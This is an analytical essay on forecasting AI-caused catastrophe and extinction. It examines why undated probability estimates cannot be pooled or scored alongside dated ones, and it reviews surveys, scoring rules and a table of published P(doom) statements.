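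Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the undated question in its original wording. Each model gave a probability, a 90 percent interval and a short explanation. The median probability was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The middle 90 percent of the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question in 2023 gave probabilities between 0 and 70 percent.

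Kauk used a single prompt and never varied the forecast period, so the study can't show whether language models give lower numbers for shorter periods. Kauk did vary how long the models reasoned before answering, but this barely changed their estimates. The 241 answers agree closely, but they have no period because the question gave none. They also aren't independent of the human surveys. Kauk found that 18 percent of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and concludes that the models probably reflect an average of what people have written. If so, the models' 10 percent estimate is undated partly because their training data includes undated human forecasts.

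AI systems may answer differently when a question has a date. Those in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook gave probabilities under 5 percent for 2050, compared with 10 percent for the undated question. But that project covers a different catastrophe and uses different systems and methods, so the comparison is weak evidence that the date matters. Kauk describes the measurement as inexpensive and suggests varying the wording. Adding "by 2050" to the prompt would be an easy first change.

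### Asking the same people about several dates

A forecaster who sees two periods side by side can hardly overlook them. The AI Impacts survey asked roughly 300 respondents how likely it is that technological progress will become explosively fast within 2 years of high-level machine intelligence, and within 30 years. The medians in 2023 were 20 and 80 percent. For AI becoming vastly better than humans, they were 10 percent after 2 years and 60 percent after 30. So AI researchers are able to take the length of a period into account, but this doesn't show that they do so when they see only one period, as everyone who got the extinction question did.

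A dated survey forecast refers to a definite event, but the number people give still depends on how the question uses dates. For HLMI, AI Impacts gave half its respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. Grace and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities. Respondents given fixed years reached a 50 percent chance of HLMI after 34 years, while those given fixed probabilities reached it after 17. Nobody knows which format produces more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally.

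The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, routinely asks its participants about several dates. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) covers 2030, 2050 and 2100, with separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the panel's spring 2026 question concerns a catastrophe in which AI causes the death of at least a tenth of the world's population. That excludes a loss of control without deaths, which the AI Impacts question includes, and it includes disasters that most of humanity survives. A difference between the two surveys' forecasts therefore could not be attributed to the date alone.

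The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used the same three end dates. It predates ChatGPT, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives its result as a chance near 3 percent that AI causes human extinction this century, which was the median among specialists in AI risk. The superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-range questions, gave 0.38 percent for the same event by the same date. A difference in horizon cannot explain that gap, so plenty of disagreement remains even when everyone answers the same question.

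The institute later brought sceptics and concerned experts together in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, about 170 times the sceptics' median of 0.12 percent. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

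The longer period does not explain all of this convergence, because the outcome changed as well. The thousand-year question also counted major declines in population and very low well-being, which fall short of an existential catastrophe. Some of the sceptics' rise from 0.12 to 30 percent comes from that wider definition, but the two medians alone are not enough to tell how much. Even if only a tenth of the 30 points were for existential catastrophes, the sceptics would expect about 3 percent over the thousand years, some 25 times their figure for this century. People with such views would give very different numbers for "by 2100" and "ever", so an undated number from one of them would be nearly useless to anyone who needs a probability for 2050.

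### Why the hundred-year limit changed so little

The gap in the AI Impacts data may be small because researchers expect nearly all of the danger within the next century. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* thought it logically possible but far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a hundred years away. On the single-transition view, a hundred-year limit excludes little of the risk if the transition comes this century.

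The other explanation is that many respondents ignore the period. Psychologists have long known that people's judgements respond too weakly to quantities such as the number of lives at stake, and the same can happen with the length of a forecast period. In a test described in Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting*, forecasters estimated the chance that Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would fall within three months or within six. Ordinary forecasters gave nearly the same probability for both periods, while superforecasters gave a clearly higher one for six months. If the danger to a regime is constant, a person who says 20 percent for three months should say 36 percent for six, because 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Someone who says 20 percent both times is probably judging how unstable the regime looks, which doesn't depend on the number of months.

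The same could easily happen with "human extinction within the next 100 years", because the extinction is much more vivid than the time limit. AI Impacts discusses a related worry, that people with little practice using probabilities may say "5 percent" when they mean something far smaller. A respondent who uses 5 percent to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" has no reason to change the number when the period changes.

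These explanations are hard to tell apart with a hundred-year limit, because the gap would be small under either one. Shorter periods would work better. In 2023 the respondents' combined forecast was a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The next table treats the respondents as a single forecaster who thinks that HLMI is certain to come eventually, that any catastrophe would follow it immediately, and that the eventual probability of catastrophe is 16.2 percent.

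| End of the period | Probability if the danger comes with HLMI | Answer if the respondent ignores the period | Mean in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% | 16.2% | no such version |
| 2047 | 8.1% | 16.2% | no such version |
| 2123 | between 8.1% and 16.2% | 16.2% | 14.4% |

If the question had an end date of 2047, the two columns would differ by 8 points, which a survey of this size could easily detect. With an end date of 2123, the columns may be almost the same. The reported 14.4 percent fits the HLMI column if 89 percent of the chance of HLMI falls before 2123, and it fits the other column about as well after allowing for sampling error.

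The respondents' own timelines lend the first explanation only partial support. When AI Impacts asked when all occupations, rather than all tasks, would be fully automatable, the 50 percent date was 2116 instead of 2047. Grace and colleagues find this surprising, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly. If the danger waits for machines that can do every job, only about half of it falls within the hundred years, and the mean for that version should have been about 8 percent. It was 14.4. So the claim that researchers expect nearly all of the danger by 2123 holds on one wording of the timeline question and fails on another. (It could still hold on both if the most worried respondents also expect the earliest arrival, because they contribute most to the mean.)

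It is just as possible that some respondents ignore the time limit and others apply it. Suppose that people's probabilities of an eventual catastrophe average 16.2 percent, and that half of that probability falls after 2123. If nearly four fifths of the respondents ignore the limit and the rest apply it properly, the average for the hundred-year version is 14.4 percent, as in the survey. We can't tell from the means alone whether the group is mixed in this way or everyone reads carefully and expects the danger soon.

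Respondents to the undated version may also have assumed a period. Someone who takes the question to be about this century or the lifetime of people now alive will give much the same number as someone who reads "within the next 100 years". If so, the gap would be small because the two groups answered nearly the same question, and it would not be evidence of how much risk respondents see after 2123.

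Changes between survey rounds provide weak further evidence. From 2022 to 2023, the 50 percent date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, while the mean answer to the undated question rose only from 15.7 to 16.2 percent and the median stayed at 5 percent. If respondents had been thinking of a fairly near date, such as 2050, an earlier arrival of HLMI should have raised their numbers noticeably. Their answers need not have changed if they were giving an eventual probability or ignoring time altogether. But only 149 people answered the undated version in 2022, which leaves a wide margin of error. By the end of 2024, the HLMI date was another five years earlier and the undated median had doubled. The shorter timetable might explain that increase, but so might the news about AI in the fourteen months between the two rounds.

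Respondents' insensitivity to the period seems to explain at least part of the result. The same respondents rated losing control of AI as more probable than all kinds of AI catastrophe combined, so it would be surprising if they had handled the hundred-year limit with perfect care. Only a version of the question with a shorter limit could show how much this insensitivity explains.

### What follows for an aggregate

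If researchers expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, an undated forecast from one of them closely approximates a hundred-year forecast. When two out of five forecasts in an aggregate for 2123 are undated, the error is 0.4 × 1.8, or about 0.7 points, which few people would object to.

The approximation doesn't work for earlier dates. Under the table's assumptions, the probability by 2047 is 8.1 percent, so undated forecasts of 16.2 percent are twice as high. If two in five forecasts are again undated, the mean is 11.3 percent, and the result for 2050 would be similar. The proportional error is much larger for 2030, because HLMI probably won't have arrived by then on these respondents' timelines. They may have shortened their timelines since 2023, which would reduce the error, but a compiler would have to find out by how much.

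Some survey respondents may give the same number whatever year they are asked about, but that wouldn't justify pooling undated forecasts with dated ones. Someone who gives 16 percent for catastrophe by 2030, by 2050 and by 2123 is consistent only if she thinks the whole danger falls before 2030. Otherwise, her answer measures how worried she is, and averaging it with a considered forecast for 2050 doesn't turn it into a probability for 2050.

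Stating a date in the question doesn't guarantee that forecasters take it into account. A compiler has reason to be wary of a dated figure when each respondent saw only one period, and more reason to trust figures from people who had to give estimates for several dates at once and make them consistent. This lowers the value of some dated forecasts without raising the value of undated ones.

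## Can a forecast without a date be scored?

Some survey respondents seem to pay little attention to the period in a question, so a compiler has good reason to check how accurate each forecaster has been. To check a forecast, somebody first has to resolve it, which means settling whether the event happened. "Catastrophe by the end of 2030" resolves as yes on the day of the catastrophe, or as no on 1 January 2031. The usual measure of accuracy is then the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

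score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose the expert had said "20 percent by the end of 2030" and a sceptic had said 2 percent. If no catastrophe happens by then, the expert scores 0.04 and the sceptic 0.0004. If one does happen, and people survive to score the forecasts, the expert scores 0.64 and the sceptic 0.96.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. If she believes 20 percent, she expects a score of 0.160 for reporting 20 percent, 0.192 for reporting 2 percent and 0.250 for reporting 50 percent.

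### What an undated 20 percent can earn

"AI will one day cause a catastrophe" can resolve as yes but never as no, because the catastrophe could always come later. The claim would be false if humanity died out for some other reason, but nobody would be left to record the result. The expert who says only "20 percent" therefore gets a Brier score of 0.64 if the catastrophe happens and no score until then. If it hasn't happened by 2500, she will still have no credit for the 80 percent chance she gave to avoiding it.

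An undated forecast can be scored only if the catastrophe happens, so scoring no longer rewards honesty. The expected penalty is F(∞) × (1 − p)², where F(∞) is the probability that the catastrophe ever happens and p is the stated forecast. The penalty falls to zero when p is 100 percent, so a forecaster who cared only about her score should say "100 percent", whatever she believed.

Anyone who holds the invented curve and reaches the end of 2050 safely should lower the eventual probability from 20 percent to (20 − 8) / (100 − 8), or 13 percent. But if the expert instead believes in a single transition that hasn't happened yet, 20 percent is still the right number, so a critic can't accuse her of inconsistency for repeating it in 2050.

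Scoring matters for aggregates that give more weight to people with better track records. *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that it takes around 100 resolved questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. When forecasts have dates, a track record can build up long before the last question resolves. For example, in *Predictions scorecard*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) graded predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that he had published a year earlier, although some of their dates ran to 2050.

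An undated forecast adds nothing to the forecaster's record unless the catastrophe happens. The compiler could give her an average weight, but then forecasters would benefit from leaving out the date. If no catastrophe had happened by the end of 2030, he would reduce the weight of someone who had said "20 percent by 2030" but not of someone who had said only "20 percent". He could instead base her weight on her record on dated questions, which is a fair measure of her skill, but he would still be applying that weight to a number that isn't a probability of catastrophe by 2050.

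### Grading old forecasts

Researchers who grade old forecasts have run into similar problems. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. One of his sources was a 2013 study of technology forecasts by Fye and colleagues. He commissioned a follow-up from the same researchers, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which set out to verify at least 400 forecasts and find out whether accuracy varied with time frame, method or subject.

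A forecast needs a time frame to enter that comparison, and all thirteen that Muehlhauser quotes from the follow-up's data have one, either a single year or a range. Some are still impossible to grade. One forecast from 1964 predicts that "reliable weather forecasts" will come into use between 1972 and 1988, but doesn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Another from the same year predicts a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. It could come true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

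Most of these old forecasts have a date but no probability, the opposite of the expert's "20 percent". Graders can count how many came true, but they can't tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was overconfident. It's also unclear what success rate to compare the count with. Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term forecasts succeed less often than random guesses, but Muehlhauser doesn't find their model of random guessing convincing. A coin toss is a sensible baseline for "will this president still be in office on a given date". But nobody knows how often a forecast that a technology will arrive by 1988 would come true by chance, and the question doesn't make sense for a forecast with no end date.

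In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) extracted 237 unconditional forecasts of events from fourteen documents on countries such as Iran, Iraq and Sudan. The documents came from the US intelligence community and two private publishers. Readers wrote down the probability they thought the document implied for each event, setting aside their own opinions. Where a document had no clear period, the researchers chose one and asked for the probability that the event would happen within it. Other people, who had not seen the documents, judged whether each event had happened.

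The readers agreed fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.7 among the three who read everything, although one reader's probabilities averaged 71 percent and another's 62. They sometimes differed widely on single events. A 2007 intelligence estimate described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. When asked how likely the estimate made this by July 2009, the readers answered 70, 30 and 50 percent.

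Readers of an intelligence estimate have pages of context. Someone who applied the same method to the expert's "20 percent" would have to pick a period, say to the end of 2030, and ask readers what probability she meant for that period. A reader who thinks she meant an eventual probability, and who has the invented curve in mind, would write 2 percent, while one who assumes her number already applies to that period would write 20. If no catastrophe happens by then, the second answer scores a hundred times worse than the first, only because the two readers interpreted her differently.

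Some researchers doubt the method even for ordinary political forecasts. Muehlhauser wants to see more validation before he relies on it. In a later study, Stastny and Lehner had five analysts impute probabilities from intelligence reports, and concluded that a prediction market inside the intelligence community was significantly more accurate than the reports. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (Mandel, 2019) disputes that conclusion. The analysts had first stated their own forecasts on the same questions, which may have influenced the probabilities they imputed.

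### When nobody is left to keep score

Setting a date only partly helps when the forecast is about extinction, because the forecast can resolve as no but nobody will be there to resolve it as yes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts was to define the event, set a deadline and wait, and Harford remarks that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of all humans. If the probability of extinction is q and a forecaster states p, her expected penalty is (1 − q) × p². This is lowest at p = 0, so a forecaster who cared only about her score would deny any danger.

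| Event | Forecast with a date | Forecast without a date |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that leaves survivors | Gets a score either way; honesty pays | Gets a score only if it happens; "100 percent" pays |
| Human extinction | Gets a score only if it doesn't happen; "0 percent" pays | Never gets a score |

The objection fails for the many forecasts of AI catastrophe that are about events that would leave survivors. A date still allows three kinds of check on forecasts of extinction.

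People can score forecasts on survival so far, but it is weak evidence. Suppose a compiler thinks the expert who says 20 percent by 2030 and the sceptic who says 2 percent are equally likely to be right. The expert gave survival an 80 percent chance and the sceptic gave it 98 percent, so reaching 2031 safely should move the compiler only from 50–50 to about 55–45 in the sceptic's favour. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" within a decade will be about as hard to test in September 2036.

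A compiler can learn more from forecasts of smaller losses, because these losses happen more often and leave people to count them. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO) applies this idea. According to Harford, its AI forecasters estimate the chances of disasters caused by AI, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. The smaller events can resolve either way within a few years. If the systems set those probabilities far too low, a compiler has a reason to distrust their figure for a billion deaths. A compiler can also check the forecasts for consistency before any of them resolve, since a loss of a billion lives can't be more likely than a loss of a thousand over the same period. The Forecasting Research Institute has used a similar mixture with people. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the expert panel LEAP forecasts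 a catastrophe that kills over 10 percent of humanity, a smaller harmful event and the financial losses from cybercrime.

An AI forecaster of this kind is usually an ordinary leading model inside a program that takes it through a long research process. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which one assessed the prospects of a project to end respiratory infections. The question had to be very precise, so the system was asked whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and it gave a probability of 7 percent.

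It is unclear how far to trust such systems on AI risk. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that both have underestimated AI progress year after year. In one case they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of math problems, within the year. Their accuracy over decades is also unknown. The essay's ideal test would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and have it forecast those events, so nobody would have to wait for the answers.

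The remaining check uses intermediate events that would make a catastrophe more or less likely. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and drew up 75 questions whose answers would change people's minds about AI risk. They then estimated how informative each question would be about whether AI causes human extinction by 2100. Suppose the expert means 20 percent by 2100 and gives some warning sign a 25 percent chance of appearing by 2028. She says she will raise her forecast to 50 percent if the sign appears and lower it to 10 percent if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20. In 2029 a compiler can score her 25 percent forecast and check whether she revised her extinction forecast as she said she would.

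She could do the same with "20 percent, ever" if the warning sign had a date. The compiler would then be scoring her forecast of the sign.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Another approach scores forecasts without resolving them. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions win bigger prizes. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and get near the truth therefore does best by doing the same.

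A forecaster rewarded for agreeing with others might expect them to be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if all three agree. They could all say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. The lazy outcomes stop being stable if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person will do the work regardless, and if everyone believes that people who do the work will reach the same answer.

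To test reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and asked them to forecast things like oil prices and COVID-19 cases less than four weeks ahead. The first group competed for prizes based on Brier scores. The reciprocal-scoring group competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the control group's prizes were drawn by lot. On the main measure, the reciprocal-scoring group was as accurate as the Brier group, and both did better than the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal-scoring group did slightly worse than the Brier group. The experiment had to use questions that resolved quickly, so it can't show that the method works for forecasts about 2100.

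The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used reciprocal scoring for all its questions beyond 2030. Hadshar reports, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, that people who were better at predicting others' forecasts were less worried about extinction. The AI specialists' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, but the median among the five with scores in the top fifth was 0.24 percent. Weighting people by these scores would therefore have lowered the aggregate a great deal. It isn't clear that forecasts should be weighted this way, because the superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

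Reciprocal scoring can produce a score for an undated question, because the other group's median exists as soon as its members have answered, but it gives contestants the wrong incentive. Suppose the other group is the five forecasters who share the invented curve, whose median is 8 or 20 percent depending on how most of them read the question. A contestant who knows their beliefs perfectly still has to guess which reading will prevail, and the prize rewards her for that guess. The theory also requires everyone to expect that hard work leads to the same answer, but here it leads to a different answer for each reading.

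Adding the word "ever" would fix the question. Reciprocal scoring could then work about as well for the probability that a catastrophe ever happens as for the probability that one happens by 2100, since nobody can wait for either to resolve. This would give a better estimate of F(∞).

### Unreliable with or without a date

Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities of AI extinction as a basis for policy, whether or not they have dates. In October 2026 they reissued their 2024 essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and added a preface in which they say the newer estimates are no more rigorous. They ask what a government should do if the two of them predicted an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years. That forecast has a clear event, a number and a date, but nobody would act on it without seeing the evidence.

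Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments must justify the probabilities behind their policies. A government that restricts the release of AI models, for example, burdens people who may reasonably disagree, so it owes them an explanation of the number it relied on. An insurer can base its explanation on past accidents among similar drivers, but Narayanan and Kapoor find no such reference class for AI extinction. Others have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these gives any information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A reliable theory could replace past cases, as physics helps to do for asteroid impacts, but they see no such theory for AI.

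If they are right about accidents, AIRO's smaller losses are less useful than they look. A forecaster could be excellent at predicting AI accidents that kill a thousand people and know nothing about superintelligence. How much we can learn from the smaller events depends on whether the same failures would cause the largest disasters, and nobody has shown that they would.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who run dated panels, give a partial answer in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They accept that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find. But they argue that judgements people dismiss as unmeasurable already play a central part in policy debates, so it is better to measure them as well as possible. They add that even modest gains, limited to the next one to five years, could save many lives in expectation.

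That answer is more convincing for the next few years than for 2100. A good reciprocal score shows that a forecaster understands her colleagues, and a government could hardly offer that to the public as a justification. The two sides differ little on near-term questions. Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable, and the new preface says that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good. Their criticism is a reason for a compiler to be modest about an aggregate for 2050. It applies at least as strongly to the undated forecasts he left out, which offer even fewer ways to check whether the forecasters know what they are talking about.

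## Which published forecasts qualify for an aggregate at a given horizon?

A compiler who wants to pool forecasts of the probability that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2100 first has to check that each survey median, interview answer or post on X is about that event and that period. This check is mostly clerical, but very few forecasts pass it.

### The admission test

The compiler answers five questions about each forecast using its original publication, because later lists and news stories often drop details.

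1. Who made the forecast? A name or a stable pseudonym is enough. Without one, he may count the same person twice.
2. When did they make it? He needs the date to work out when some periods end, and to spot forecasts that are too old to use.
3. What event does it cover? Extinction, for example, is narrower than existential catastrophe.
4. What does it assume? Some forecasts assume that somebody builds AGI, or that governments do nothing.
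5. When does its period end? If a forecast covers "the next ten years", he adds ten years to the day of the statement.

A forecast goes into the aggregate if its event, assumptions and end date all match the aggregate's. If only the end date differs, the forecast belongs in an aggregate for that other date. If it has no end date, the person compiling the aggregate leaves it out and writes down why.

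A forecast's assumptions can matter as much as its date. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century, from all causes, at about one in six. That figure allows for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. He said in an interview that his best guess for the same risk would be about one in three, twice as high, if people mostly carried on ignoring the dangers.

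The compiler can allow some tolerance on the end date. "Before 2100" ends a year earlier than "by the end of 2100", which hardly matters. The invented curve gives 15 percent for 2100, and twenty more years would add less than 3 points even if the hazard stopped falling. The compiler should set the tolerance before looking at the percentages, or he may stretch it for the forecasts he likes.

### Ten statements

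The next table applies the test to statements by eight people, seven of them well known. The target is human extinction from AI by the end of 2100, with no special assumptions.

| Forecaster | Forecast | First source | Period ends | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10%, AI kills all humans within a decade | Post on X, September 2026 | September 2036 | Use for 2036 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9%, AI wipes out humanity within 100 years | Podcast interview, June 2024 | June 2124 | Use for 2124 |
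| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.999999% | Post on X, March 2024 | No date | Exclude |
| Toby Ord | About 10%, existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century | *The Precipice*, 2020 | 2120 | Use for 2120, with the broader event |
| Dario Amodei | 25%, things go "really, really badly" | Axios, September 2025 | No date | Exclude; the event is also vague |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20%, AI destroys humanity | Public remarks, March 2024 | No date | Exclude |
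| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Public question session, June 2024 | No date | Exclude |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20%, extinction within 30 years | BBC radio, December 2024 | December 2054 | Use for 2054, if the period is his own |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50%, extinction | Interview and post on X, 2026 | No date | Exclude; it also seems to assume superintelligence |
| The developer of 15.ai | Under 1%, extinction by 2100 | Post on X, September 2026 | 2100 | Admit, as an upper limit |

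None of the seven well-known people has a forecast that ends in 2100. The only forecast that qualifies is an upper limit from a software engineer who goes by the name 15. On 9 September 2026 he gave his P(doom) as under 1 percent, without a time period, so that post doesn't qualify. His post the next day does, because it kept the same percentage and specified that he meant human extinction by 2100.

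Hinton gave two numbers at the June 2024 session, over 50 percent as his own impression and 10 to 20 percent after allowing for what other people think, but he gave no period for either. A compiler pooling many people's opinions might prefer the higher number, because the lower one already includes some of the others' views. Newspapers reported his radio answer that December as the chance of extinction within thirty years, so the compiler should listen to the recording to check whether Hinton himself set that limit. Even if he did, the compiler can't apply it to the "over 50 percent" from June.

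Irving has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute. In a footnote to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) lists Irving's estimate beside Hubinger's and notes that Irving specified no time horizon in the interview. Klainerman, a mathematician, considers fears of extinction widely exaggerated, but his footnote is more careful about periods and assumptions than most lists of such forecasts. It also includes Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gives a 70 percent risk within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That period ends in September 2029 if he made the forecast in September 2026. But the forecast comes second-hand from a news site, and it can be pooled only with forecasts that make the same assumption.

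### How dates get lost

A volunteer-edited online table of P(doom) estimates listed 39 people on 29 November 2026. It has a column for the date of each statement but none for the period the forecast covers. Notes under the table give a period with a definite end for only three people (Hubinger, Yampolskiy and the developer of 15.ai). A note on Paul Christiano also gives a period, but one that starts when somebody builds powerful AI. The other 35 entries have only a percentage and, in some cases, a remark about what it means.

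Some of those people did give a time period. Ord's row lists 10 percent with no period, although the headline of the news article it cites includes "this century". The row is also dated October 2023, when the article appeared, instead of 2020, when his book did. A reader who knew that Ord meant a hundred years and counted from the table's date would get 2123 instead of 2120.

The table dates an estimate of 5 to 50 percent by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to May 2025, but the interview it cites is from May 2011. Somebody seems to have entered the date they looked it up. If Legg had said "within ten years", the mistake would have moved the end of the period from 2021 to 2035. Nine other rows have no date for when the forecast was made.

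The table can also attach a time period to a forecast that was published without one. Its note on Yampolskiy applies "within the next 100 years" to the whole range from 99.9 to 99.999999 percent, but the higher figure comes from a post that contains only the number and a link.

Academic work may also report a dated forecast as undated. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median probability of 5 percent for human extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100. The appendix to a later academic review states that the conference survey gave no time frame. Aird (2020), who compiled a public database of existential-risk estimates, thinks the appendix is wrong based on the original report's wording, but he isn't certain.

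Copying can also introduce errors into the percentages. A machine-readable copy of Aird's database lists Christiano's estimate of about 10 percent as 1 percent, and the investor Jaan Tallinn's 33 to 50 percent as a probability of 41.5, or 4,150 percent. The compiler would notice the second error but could easily miss the first.

Journalists often change a forecast's date because they are interested in something else. Shendruk, who turned Hubinger's decade into "by 2030", was arguing that all such numbers are hunches. Her article also has a table of five estimates with no period, followed by a chart of forecasts for extinction by 2100. Her argument doesn't depend on the dates, but a reader who takes the numbers from the article will mix up three kinds of forecast.

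### What the collections do

Aird started his database because people were relying on so few estimates. In the post introducing it, *Database of existential risk estimates*, he bets that most of his readers have seen figures from the 2008 survey, which reportedly had only 13 participants. He took many entries from the academic review, which three researchers compiled between 2017 and 2020, according to CSER, a research centre in Cambridge. He added others from books, interviews and online comments.

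The database includes forecasts with and without dates, and Aird warns on the front sheet that estimates in the same category may cover different periods and different events. A database can reasonably include both kinds, as long as readers don't average the column of percentages.

A copy of the 2020 version has extra columns that convert estimates of existential risk from all causes into a probability per century, assuming the yearly risk is constant. Eight rows give a number of years, and their average is 18.2 percent per century. Four other rows have a question mark instead, so the formulas return an error or nothing and the average leaves them out.

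The spreadsheet therefore applies the test for dates automatically, but not very well. One of the four missing estimates is "at or above 3 percent" for extinction "in the next century". It has a period, but nobody entered that period as a number. Adding the estimate as 3 percent would lower the average to 16.5. The spreadsheet also doesn't check which event each estimate covers. The highest of the eight figures comes from Martin Rees, who gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century, and a civilisation can collapse without everyone dying. Without his figure, the average of the other seven is 13.5 percent.

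A better approach is to sort the estimates by period before combining them. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looks to history for possible starting points for forecasts of AI risk, such as how often species die out after a more intelligent one arrives. He separates the estimates into risk over ten years, risk over fifty years, and risk per event, which includes the chance that the invention of superhuman AI ever leads to extinction. He can use undated estimates because he never averages them with dated ones.

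In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed 44 people who research the long-term effects of AI. In one question, he asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30 percent and the mean was 40 percent. He set no time limit, so the compiler of an aggregate can't use these answers for any particular year.

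In an earlier survey, from 2020, 75 researchers were asked how likely an existential catastrophe due to AI was, both at any time and within the next fifty years. The mean was 23 percent for any time and 12 percent for fifty years, and the medians were 10 and 5 percent. The compiler can use the fifty-year answers in an aggregate for 2070. Using the undated answers instead would nearly double what this group contributes to the mean. AI Impacts found a much smaller gap between dated and undated answers, but its dated question covered a hundred years, which leaves out less of the future.

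A forecast can contain a year and still have no horizon. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, published two figures for AI risk in 2022, each combining the views of 11 members. One was a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe comes before advanced AI. The other was a 38 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI, assuming somebody develops AGI by 2070. The year 2070 is a deadline for AGI, not for the catastrophe, so only the 25 percent figure can go into an aggregate for AI takeover by 2100.

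The 25 percent and 38 percent figures are not directly comparable, because only the 38 percent assumes AGI. A post by another organisation in effect divided 25 by 38 and suggested that takeover makes up about two thirds of all AI risk. Eli Lifland, who had run the Samotsvety survey, pointed out the mismatch. The group gave an 81 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100, so its probability of takeover given transformative AI is 0.25 / 0.81, or 31 percent. Dividing 31 by 38 gives a share of about 82 percent. The writer accepted the correction. This share is still rough, because the 38 percent assumes AGI by 2070 and the 31 percent assumes transformative AI by 2100.

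A survey from February 2026 comes closer to qualifying. The organisers of a summit on existential security asked AI safety leaders and others who attended for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34. The question covers the right period but doesn't mention AI. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard and put most of the probability on indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Another gave extinction less than 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The compiler can't separate extinction by AI from the rest, so the survey belongs in an aggregate of existential risk from all causes.

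### When the date matches but the event doesn't

The University of Queensland and MIT survey of 272 experts shows that a shared date can be of little help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts all forecast the same period, from late 2025 to late 2030, and on average gave a 21.5 percent chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm if organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks.

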